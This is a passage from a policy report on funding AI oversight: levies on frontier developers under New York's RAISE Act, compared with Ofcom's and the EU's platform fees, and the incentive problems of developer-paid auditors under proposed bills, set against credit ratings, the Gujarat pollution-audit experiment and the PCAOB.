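Few studies compare large numbers of regulators by funding source to see which were tougher on industry. *Who pays for banking supervision?* examines why countries choose levies or public money, but not the effects of that choice. The OECD's survey compares how short of money regulators said they were, and Kisin and Manela studied only banks that paid fees.

Political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known index of regulators' independence, which scores agencies on their legal protection from government. It gives a higher score to agencies funded by industry fees than to those funded by the state budget, so the assumption that fees make regulators more independent of government is built into the score. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), found that legal independence of this general kind did go with independence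 in practice, measured by how often agency heads changed and whether they left when governments changed. However, an overall score can't isolate the effect of funding, and heads who are safe from politicians may still be close to industry.

Without a large study, the best available evidence comes from comparing individual regulators that share one feature of their funding and differ in another.

| Regulator | Who paid | Who could change the amount | What happened |
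|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Thrift Supervision, 2003 to 2008 | Thrifts | Thrifts, by merging or changing charter | It was lenient with its largest payer |
| Britain's Financial Services Authority, 2011/12 | Financial firms | Its own board | Levies rose about 10 percent during austerity |
| Britain's Health and Safety Executive, from 2010 | Mostly taxpayers | Ministers | Ministers cut its funding by 35 percent |
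| CFTC, 2025 | Taxpayers | Congress | It lost many staff |
| SEC, 2025 | Exchanges and companies that issue securities | Congress | 18 percent of staff left, with no cut in its appropriation |
| OCC, 2024 to 2026 | Banks | The Comptroller | Staff were set to fall 24 percent, despite a large surplus |
| NRC, 2025 to 2026 | Mostly nuclear companies | Congress, with the president limiting some fees | The budget rose 3 percent and direct staff fell 7 percent |

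### Who pays and who can change the amount

The thrift regulator and Britain's Financial Services Authority were both funded by fees from the firms they supervised, but only thrifts could reduce their regulator's income by leaving. That power explains the regulators' different records better than fee funding does, though the banking crisis had also strengthened the British regulator's position.

Congress sets the budgets of both the CFTC and the SEC, but different groups pay for them. Both agencies lost many staff in 2025. This also supports the view that who pays matters less than who sets the amount, although the same administration was shrinking both agencies.

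The OCC and the NRC show that the choice between fees and taxes doesn't always determine how easily a regulator can be weakened. The executive branch didn't need to cut either agency's income, because it could act on the staff directly. Appointing an agency's head and controlling its hiring can matter more than setting its budget.

Who controls the amount of a regulator's funding therefore explains more than who pays it, but the evidence is seven cases, five of them financial regulators and none of them overseeing AI. Control over funding also explains budgets better than it explains lenient decisions. The NRC was lenient with Davis-Besse's owner, which had no control over the NRC's income, and the firm in Laffont and Tirole's model can profit from hiding information without such control.

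Who pays for a regulator still affects whether politicians have a reason to cut its budget. Cutting the tax-funded CFTC frees money for other agencies, but cutting the fee-funded SEC doesn't. The difference is minor when revenue is plentiful, but it would matter more if AI eroded taxes on work, because legislators would then be looking for savings every year.

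## Levies on AI developers and online platforms

From January 1, 2027, New York will bill the largest AI developers for the office that oversees them. The state put this office in its Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers, but left the formula for the AI levy to be decided later. Britain and the EU have written more detailed rules for charging online platforms, though a court has found fault with the EU's.

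### New York's levy

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Section 1428 of the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) imposes the levy on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

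No such company may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost. The shares must cover the department's "direct and indirect costs" of administering the Act. The disclosure statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office doesn't judge a model before accepting the statement. New York can charge developers without running a licensing system because they aren't paying for a decision, as drug companies do when they pay the FDA.

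The penalties listed for breaking the ban on operating are mild. If a developer doesn't pay, the office can hold a hearing and demand an amount equal to the unpaid bill. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this as recovering the debt. A developer that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but non-payment isn't a listed violation. The Act sets out no procedure for shutting down a developer that refuses to pay. Most will presumably pay anyway, because a public fight with New York would hurt them more than the levy.

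Levies have long funded the department. Adrienne Harris (2025), who then ran it, told legislators at the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that it was "fully funded through assessments" and received no money from the state's general fund. It regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, so losing one AI developer would hardly affect the department as a whole, but banks and insurers would object to covering the AI office's costs.

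Harris also said that when she took over in 2021, the department was underfunded and understaffed despite its levies, with years-long backlogs of applications. Some of the money the department collects from industry goes to other state programs, such as firefighter training and newborn health screening. New York's constitution lets agencies spend only what the legislature appropriates, so legislators can still hold down the AI office's budget even though developers pay for it.

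But with political support, the department has built specialist teams quickly. It hired more than 25 experts to supervise the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, which it has regulated since 2022. Its cryptocurrency team had more than 60 people by early 2025.

New York could have afforded to pay for AI oversight from taxes. Governor Hochul has launched a $55 million AI research center at a state university, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, pays for oversight from taxes. Its frontier model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no levy. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles them within its ordinary budget.

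### What "pro rata" leaves open

Large developers must pay "in pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The wording would allow equal shares, or shares based on revenue, computing power or users. The department can settle the question by regulation, because the Act gives it broad power to write rules. DWT notes that California's law doesn't give its agency such power.

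The department doesn't appear to have published a formula or an amount for the assessments yet, so developers have to register by January 1 without knowing what they will owe. The new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026), published a week later, mentions the assessments but gives no formula or amount. In September, Spangler (2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) reported that DIGIT's first full-time employee would be its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company.

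The Act is also vague about which costs developers must cover. Kaitlin Asrow (2026), the department's acting superintendent, described DIGIT at the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* as a central body for digital safety and technological governance, a much wider job than overseeing frontier models. Developers owe only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, but "indirect costs" presumably include some of the rent, computers and managers that serve the whole office. The department's cryptocurrency levy covers only expenses "solely attributable" to regulating cryptocurrency firms, according to the law quoted in *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*. AI developers therefore have less protection against paying for overheads from the office's other work.

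New York's levy on AI developers probably doesn't cover the lawyers who would take them to court. The Act directs the Department of Financial Services to collect money for administering the law, not for the attorney general's cases, and the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17. If this reading is right, the state's taxpayers will pay for these cases, which are the hardest part of oversight to budget for.

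Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although they too must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The large developers therefore pay for the office to read everyone's reports. This seems fair, since a startup that has spent its money on one big training run may have little revenue.

The cryptocurrency levy is the likeliest template for the missing formula. The state began licensing these firms in 2015 but had no power to charge them for supervision until April 2022, and it took another year to adopt a formula, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023). Each firm's bill has two parts:

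- an equal share of the baseline cost of regulating all licensed firms;
- an amount that depends on the firm's size, measured by the value of its transactions and of the assets it holds for customers.

The department sorts firms into small, medium and large, and assumes that these tiers need 5, 15 and 30 percent of its supervisory hours. It bills them every quarter on an estimate and corrects the total at the end of the year. If the AI office also billed quarterly, it would avoid the long wait for cash that Australia's regulator has. The department invited comments on the crypto formula and then adopted it without changes, so AI developers may have little influence on theirs.

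New York may soon expand DIGIT's duties. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would give regulators more authority to examine how developers build models, require independent audits, and possibly restrict computing power. If legislators funded these duties through the same levy, they would have less reason to ask whether each one is worth its cost, because developers would be paying.

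A federal court challenge could end the levy. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and DWT thinks the laws in New York and California could be prime targets. If a court struck down the whole RAISE Act, DIGIT would lose both its job of overseeing frontier models and its right to charge for that work.

### Britain's online safety fees

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media companies, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Companies had to start paying for this work in the charging year from April 2026 to March 2027.

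A company pays Ofcom a fee if its "qualifying worldwide revenue" is at least £250 million, unless its revenue from British users is below £10 million. Ofcom expected to charge between 0.02 and 0.03 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue. At 0.025 percent, a company at the threshold would owe £62,500, and one with £40 billion would owe £10 million.

Ofcom calculates the rate by dividing its costs by the total revenue of all the companies that have to pay. Before companies had reported their revenue, it could only estimate the rate. It counts worldwide revenue from the regulated service, but not revenue from a company's unrelated businesses. Because worldwide revenue counts, a company can't lower its bill by recording British sales in another country.

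Platforms get their first bills under the UK's Online Safety Act more than two years after it became law, but Ofcom needed staff long before that. It paid them with income from radio frequency licences, and the Act lets it recover that start-up cost from platforms through additional fees. A new AI regulator would need a similar arrangement, because it would have to hire people to design a levy before it could collect one.

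Ofcom's low rate depends on a very large base. At 0.025 percent, a levy would need £240 billion of revenue to raise the £60 million that Britain's AI Security Institute receives each year. Frontier developers don't earn that much from their models. If their models earned £100 billion in total, the rate would have to be 0.06 percent, which is still very low.

Some AI developers may already owe Ofcom fees under the Online Safety Act, because Ofcom said in 2024 that AI tools that search several websites count as search services. These fees pay for online safety regulation, not the AI Security Institute.

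### The EU's fee and the court case

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges them a yearly fee for this supervision. It calculates the fee in four steps.

1. It estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year.
2. It divides that cost among the services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU.
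3. It caps each company's total at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income, or profit, in the preceding financial year.
4. It spreads the amount that capped companies don't pay over the companies that are still below their caps.

The Commission set the first round of fees in November 2023. They totaled about €45 million, and Meta's share was about €11 million. Meta seems to have paid the maximum, since 0.05 percent of its 2022 profit of $23.2 billion is $11.6 million, or about €11 million.

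Meta and TikTok both sued over their fees, and on September 10, 2025, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the decisions that had set them. Platforms had published user numbers based on different methods, so the Commission had applied a common method, which it set out in the individual fee decisions. The court held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, and that the Commission had to adopt it in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the Parliament and Council can veto.

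The companies got no immediate refund. The court left the fees in force for up to twelve months after its judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. The Commission called this a formal correction and said the court had found nothing wrong with the principle of the fee or the amounts.

New York's levy could face a similar challenge, because its law specifies even less than the EU's Digital Services Act, which at least makes fees depend on user numbers. If the department chose a base for the AI levy and simply put it on the invoices, developers could object that it had made a rule without following the required procedure. Adopting the formula as a regulation, as the department did for cryptocurrency firms, would remove that argument.

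### Why a cap on net income fails for AI developers

Meta also complained that companies making a loss pay nothing, however many users they have, and that others have to make up the difference. Those companies pay nothing because the fee is capped at 0.05 percent of profit. Amazon lost $2.7 billion in 2022, so under this rule it would have owed nothing in the first round.

The same rule would exempt many frontier developers, which spend more on computing power than they earn. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million at which the Commission can start supervising a service. But OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. After any year with a loss, its fee would be capped at zero, and its profitable rivals would have to pay for the Commission to supervise ChatGPT.

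A company's profit also depends on how it accounts for data centres and shares given to staff, and on how fast it chooses to grow. A developer with sales of $50 billion can make a loss every year for a decade if investors keep lending it money to build. It probably needs more supervision in those years, because it is training larger models.

The cap sensibly protects organisations such as Wikipedia, which has a very large audience but little money and would struggle to pay a fee based only on user numbers. A revenue threshold like New York's $500 million protects them just as well without exempting a company that loses money by choice.

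### Equal shares, revenue, computing power or users

Suppose four companies, all large frontier developers under New York's law, had to pay for the overseer, whose cost was estimated earlier at $110 million.

| Developer | Revenue | Profit or loss | Share of computing power | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising group with an AI division | $400 billion | $100 billion profit | 30 percent | 1 billion |
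| Chatbot company | $50 billion | $20 billion loss | 35 percent | 800 million |
| Company selling mainly to businesses | $45 billion | $5 billion loss | 30 percent | 100 million |
| New developer | $5 billion | $3 billion loss | 5 percent | 100 million |

The choice of base changes their bills enormously.

| Base | Advertising group | Chatbot company | Business seller | New developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
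| Equal shares | $27.5 million | $27.5 million | $27.5 million | $27.5 million | $110 million |
| Revenue | $88 million | $11 million | $9.9 million | $1.1 million | $110 million |
| Computing power | $33 million | $38.5 million | $33 million | $5.5 million | $110 million |
| Users | $55 million | $44 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $110 million |
| Users, with the EU's cap | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $50 million |

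With the EU's cap, the overseer would collect less than half its budget. The advertising group would pay its maximum, and no profitable company would be left to pay the remaining $60 million.

Equal shares are the easiest to calculate and the hardest to dispute, but the new developer would pay 0.55 percent of its revenue and the advertising group about 0.007 percent. Such a levy would help the largest companies keep out competitors, which Stigler expected industries to want from regulation.

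Revenue tracks ability to pay, and auditors already check it, but it is hard to decide which revenue counts. Most of the advertising group's $400 billion has little to do with AI. If the overseer counted only $50 billion of it, the group's bill would fall from $88 million to about $37 million, and the chatbot company's would rise from $11 million to about $37 million. So the companies would argue over whether an advertisement next to an AI-written answer is AI revenue. Ofcom faces a milder version of this problem when it separates regulated services from the rest of a company.

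A levy based on computing power would probably match the regulator's concerns most closely, since the developers that train the largest models tend to produce the most dangerous abilities. But companies keep their computing use secret, rent chips from one another, and can train a model in one country and sell it in another. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count only training or also the computing that serves customers. A developer that found a more efficient way to train an equally dangerous model would pay less.

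The number of users is a poor basis for a levy on AI developers, even if a court accepts the counting method. One customer may be a business that serves millions of people through the developer's model, and one employee may run hundreds of AI agents. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer knowing.

Revenue from AI services seems the best main base for a levy, with a modest part split equally among developers to cover the basic cost of keeping a file on each, much as New York does for cryptocurrency firms. AI revenue is hard to define, but legislators can write a definition into the law. The problem with a levy based on computing is harder to solve, because legislators cannot make secret computing figures easy to check.

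### Whether a levy grows as wage taxes shrink

A fixed-rate levy on AI developers would grow as taxes on work declined, because the money would have moved to the companies paying it. Supporters often say this of levies on developers in general, but New York, Ofcom and the Commission all start from the regulator's cost and divide it among the companies they charge. If developers' revenue doubled, the rate would halve and the regulator would get the same amount as before.

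A fixed-rate levy, by contrast, rises with developers' revenue. At 0.05 percent, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $25 million, two and a half times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI in 2026. Together, the four developers in the example would pay $250 million, more than twice the cost of overseeing them. Todd's figures imply that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025, and receipts from a fixed-rate levy would have grown just as fast.

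Such a levy could work even if AI companies captured only a small part of the income that workers lose. By the figures in ITIF's model, one percentage point of the American labor share is worth about $280 billion a year. If a tenth of that became frontier developers' revenue, a 0.05 percent levy on it would raise $14 million. That would be enough to fund CAISSI at its 2026 level, but it wouldn't help fund the rest of the federal budget.

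Income that workers lose to AI may go to the companies that replace them, to chipmakers, or to customers through lower prices, rather than to AI developers. If several developers sell similar models, competition could hold down their revenue even as AI displaces many workers. Wage taxes and the levy could then both raise less than expected. Taxing consumption across the whole economy, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest, would capture more of this income than a levy on ten companies.

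Revenue that grows fifteenfold in two years can also fall. If investors lost confidence and customers cut spending, income from a fixed-rate levy might halve in a year when failing developers most needed watching. A levy set to recover the overseer's costs avoids this problem as long as enough companies remain to share them. In the example above, with revenue as the base, the advertising group pays 80 percent of the costs. If it stopped developing frontier models, the chatbot company's bill would rise from $11 million to $55 million. Legislators could deal with both problems by setting a fixed rate, letting the overseer keep a reserve, and covering any remaining gap from taxes.

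Developers could also threaten to leave New York, but moving an office to New Jersey wouldn't exempt them from the state's law, which covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. A developer would have to give up its customers in the state, which has about 6 percent of Americans and much of the financial industry, to save at most a few million dollars.

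Companies sometimes withdraw a service when a payment is large compared with what they would lose by withdrawing it. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers as a new law required, while Google negotiated and agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta thought it could do without news, but an AI company could less easily stop selling its main product.

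The more serious threat to a foreign levy comes from the American government. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. A fee of 0.05 percent that only covers a regulator's costs is far smaller and easier to defend, but that may not matter to a president who sees it as an attack on American companies. A country that depends on trade with the United States could have to drop its levy even if no developer left.

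### Places without a frontier developer

Most American states, and most countries, have no frontier developer. When AI replaces workers there, the government loses income tax, while the developer's profits and highly paid staff are taxed elsewhere. A levy on frontier developers based there would raise nothing.

Charging for local use avoids this problem. New York's levy depends on where a company's models operate rather than where it has its headquarters, and the EU's fee works similarly for platforms that are mostly American. The US Supreme Court lets states tax out-of-state companies that do substantial business there, provided the tax is fairly apportioned and doesn't discriminate against them. A state that based its charge on its own costs, or on its own share of a company's sales, would probably meet these conditions.

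A small state would raise little money from such a levy. Suppose ten developers each earn $25 billion a year in the United States, with those earnings spread evenly by population. A state with 1 percent of the population, about 3.4 million people, would account for $2.5 billion. A 0.05 percent levy would raise $1.25 million there, enough for about seven staff at the $170,000 each assumed earlier. New York would raise about $7.5 million at the same rate.

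Testing a model costs the same whether a state has 3 million people or 30 million. A small state could bill developers for its entire office, as New York's law allows DIGIT to do, instead of limiting the levy to its share of sales. If all fifty states did that with a modest office costing $5 million a year, developers would pay $250 million a year for fifty teams reading much the same documents, and none of the teams could afford to test a frontier model properly. Developers would then have a strong case for asking Congress to abolish all the offices. Even a few such laws would create some duplication, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027.

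Small countries are in a weaker position than small states. A company's chatbot may have tens of millions of users in a poor country but earn very little revenue there. A levy on local revenue would then raise almost nothing, and a per-user charge at European levels might persuade the company to leave.

Sharing supervision between jurisdictions helps more than changing what the levy is charged on. The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms for all 27 EU member states and charges the companies once rather than country by country, so a country with no platforms of its own is still covered. American states could do something similar without a new agency. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York pass developers' confidential reports to other states through a secure system that financial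 regulators already use.

The RAISE Act lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments to other government bodies, and exempts the reports it sends from New York's public records law. Developers would pay for one office, and states with no AI staff could learn about serious incidents from it. But DIGIT decides what to share, and it can ask developers only for what New York's law allows. To act on a report, a state would still need its own law and someone who understood the report.

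## Private auditors paid by AI developers

New York can share developers' reports with other states, but someone still has to check whether the reports are true, and few governments have the staff for that. A legislature can instead require each developer to hire an outside auditor. The developer's payment keeps the cost out of the public budget, so a fall in wage tax revenue can't reduce funding for the audits.

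Illinois was the first state to require AI developers to hire private auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks, their published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares these audits with those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms. It sees a wider move from making companies describe their precautions to making them show that the precautions work.

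An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required outside reviews, but legislators removed the requirement. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* mentions concerns about cost and effectiveness, while *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites heavy industry influence.

### What two bills would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan bill that would require audits of large AI developers nationwide. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Each year it would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period,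 would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

The IVO would have a harder job than the annual auditor. A developer that promises in its framework to test each model once before release for help with biological weapons, and does so, would pass the audit, but the IVO could still report that one test isn't enough. Under the bill, IVOs must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. There is no agreed way to measure either, so a lot would depend on the IVO's judgement.

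The developer would choose and hire both its annual auditor and its IVO. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The bill leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also grant and revoke their licences and could order extra assessments. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

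At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no official chance to negotiate the wording first. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

A separate bill, New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would put audits back into the RAISE Act by requiring large developers to hire a verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the developer had complied with the framework, whether it had redacted its documents properly, and whether its public statements matched the findings. Until 2029, a developer could hire anyone without a financial tie to it. After that, it would have to choose a verifier accredited by DIGIT, the state's AI office. DIGIT could also temporarily bar a verifier's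 employees from taking jobs with developers. Because the bill amends the RAISE Act, the levy on developers would presumably cover the cost of accreditation.

Neither bill has got far. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed nothing further in September. It lapses when this Congress ends in early January. The New York bill has been in a Senate committee since May 15 without a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026), and a matching bill went to a State Assembly committee. Both New York bills lapse at the end of December. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce all three.

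The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from setting their own rules for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act targets. New York's levy would probably end along with the duties it funds, and the federal fee that replaced it would cover only the cost of registering developers. The sponsors' June draft had a broader ban on state laws that would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's narrower ban has no expiry date.

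### Choosing your own examiner

A developer that picks its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, and auditors know it. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove the problem, because the developer can pay a strict auditor in full this year and hire a different one next year.

The FRONTIER Act's top tier would make this worse by giving each IVO very few possible clients. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, said it would cover only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). If three IVOs split six very large developers equally, each IVO would lose half its income from these assessments when one client left. By comparison, Washington Mutual supplied at most 15 percent of its regulator's revenue. The bill requires IVOs to show that they are independent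 of the AI industry, but all the work it creates for them would come from AI developers.

One rule discourages leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't carry out. An IVO that wanted to keep its licence would therefore record every problem it found. But the rule only takes effect if somebody discovers the failure, and an IVO could be lenient for years before that happened.

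The bill also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. One argument for this is that few organisations would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also removes a pressure that company auditors face, because investors can sue them.

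### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s they mostly earned money by selling ratings to investors, and then they began charging the companies and banks whose debt they rated. Regulators had meanwhile written ratings into their rules, including those on how much capital banks must hold, so a generous rating also loosened public regulation.

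During the housing boom, banks bundled mortgages into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, hire the most generous one and pay the others little or nothing. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them.

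Mistaken forecasts of house prices explain part of this, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistakes. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes in a footnote some evidence about the fees themselves. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

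Reforms were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to demand payment up front, which made shopping around for ratings more expensive. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured-finance security, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC did so and never adopted it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

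Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested that kind of reform on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

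Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price suggested that the audit system had failed, since auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose half at random for a new system, which ran for two years.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant couldn't refuse.
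2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges revisited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants that had hired their own auditors, to check how honestly auditors reported under the ordinary system. Those auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract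 attention.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had sent them to, so better auditors didn't cause the drop.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and the average fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the few most extreme readings are given less weight.

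The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues think some of the changes would fail alone. For instance, if the only change were a fair fee from a central pool, plants could still look for a lenient auditor.

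Their results may not hold in other industries, as they acknowledge, and three differences matter for AI:

- A college could measure the smoke from the same chimney with the same instrument. Two teams assessing an AI company's safety could honestly disagree. A second team could still check narrower facts, such as whether the company ran a test, whether the logs match the report, and whether the score comes out the same again.
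- Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign. AI has a few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would be cruder, though it would still stop developers from rewarding leniency.
- The regulator in Gujarat punished polluters. In the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit gives a company no reason to change if nobody acts on it.

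The scheme described earlier, in which developers pay into a fund and an administrator hires the evaluators, closely resembles Gujarat's central pool. Neither bill includes a pool or assigns auditors. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to confirm an earlier one, but an IVO would carry it out. The government would therefore need no evaluators of its own, and it might be unable to tell which IVO was right if their findings differed.

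### Inspecting the auditors

Audits of American companies failed in a similar way in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million the year before, about half of it for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and the company went bankrupt that December. Until then, the accounting profession had largely regulated itself.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying their own auditors, but it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress declined to require it.

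The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Its income comes mainly from a levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value, rather than from the audit firms it inspects.

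Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms in countries that blocked its inspectors. The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

But this fixed only part of the problem. PCAOB inspectors found that in 39 percent of the audits inspected in 2024, auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion, down from 46 percent a year earlier. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. The levy hasn't made the board independent of politics either, because the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. The SEC has pushed out the PCAOB's chair twice since 2021, each time after a change of president.

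| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | No licensing; the Commerce Department receives the report |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The Commerce Department, through licences and extra assessments |
| S. 10373, from 2029 | The developer, from accredited verifiers | The developer | DIGIT, through accreditation |
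| Listed companies | Independent directors | The company | The PCAOB, through inspections |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, by repeating a fifth of readings |

Both AI bills use the licensing part of this model but don't create a dedicated corps of inspectors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but thinks oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen. Inspectors, like auditors, can't recheck decisions that weren't recorded.

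### What private auditors do better

Despite the conflict of interest, private auditors have advantages, the clearest of which is pay. An auditor can offer $300,000 a year to an engineer whom CAISI can't hire because of the federal pay cap. If ten developers split the salaries of 100 such engineers, each would pay $3 million a year, a negligible expense for them.

Private auditors also don't need Congress to fund them. They can hire in October, when a federal agency may be running on stopgap funding, and their income doesn't depend on whether legislators need to find savings. If AI eroded taxes on wages, developers would still have to be audited, and they would probably be better able to pay for it.

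The third advantage is expertise. Private groups already have much of the experience in testing frontier models that exists outside the companies. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outsider can criticise a developer that controls its access, although METR didn't depend on Anthropic's fees. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods, and competing IVOs might improve their tests faster than a government office following one rulebook. Fathom (2026), a group that supports independent verification, calls the bill the most complete federal framework for it so far.

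### What the government would still have to pay for

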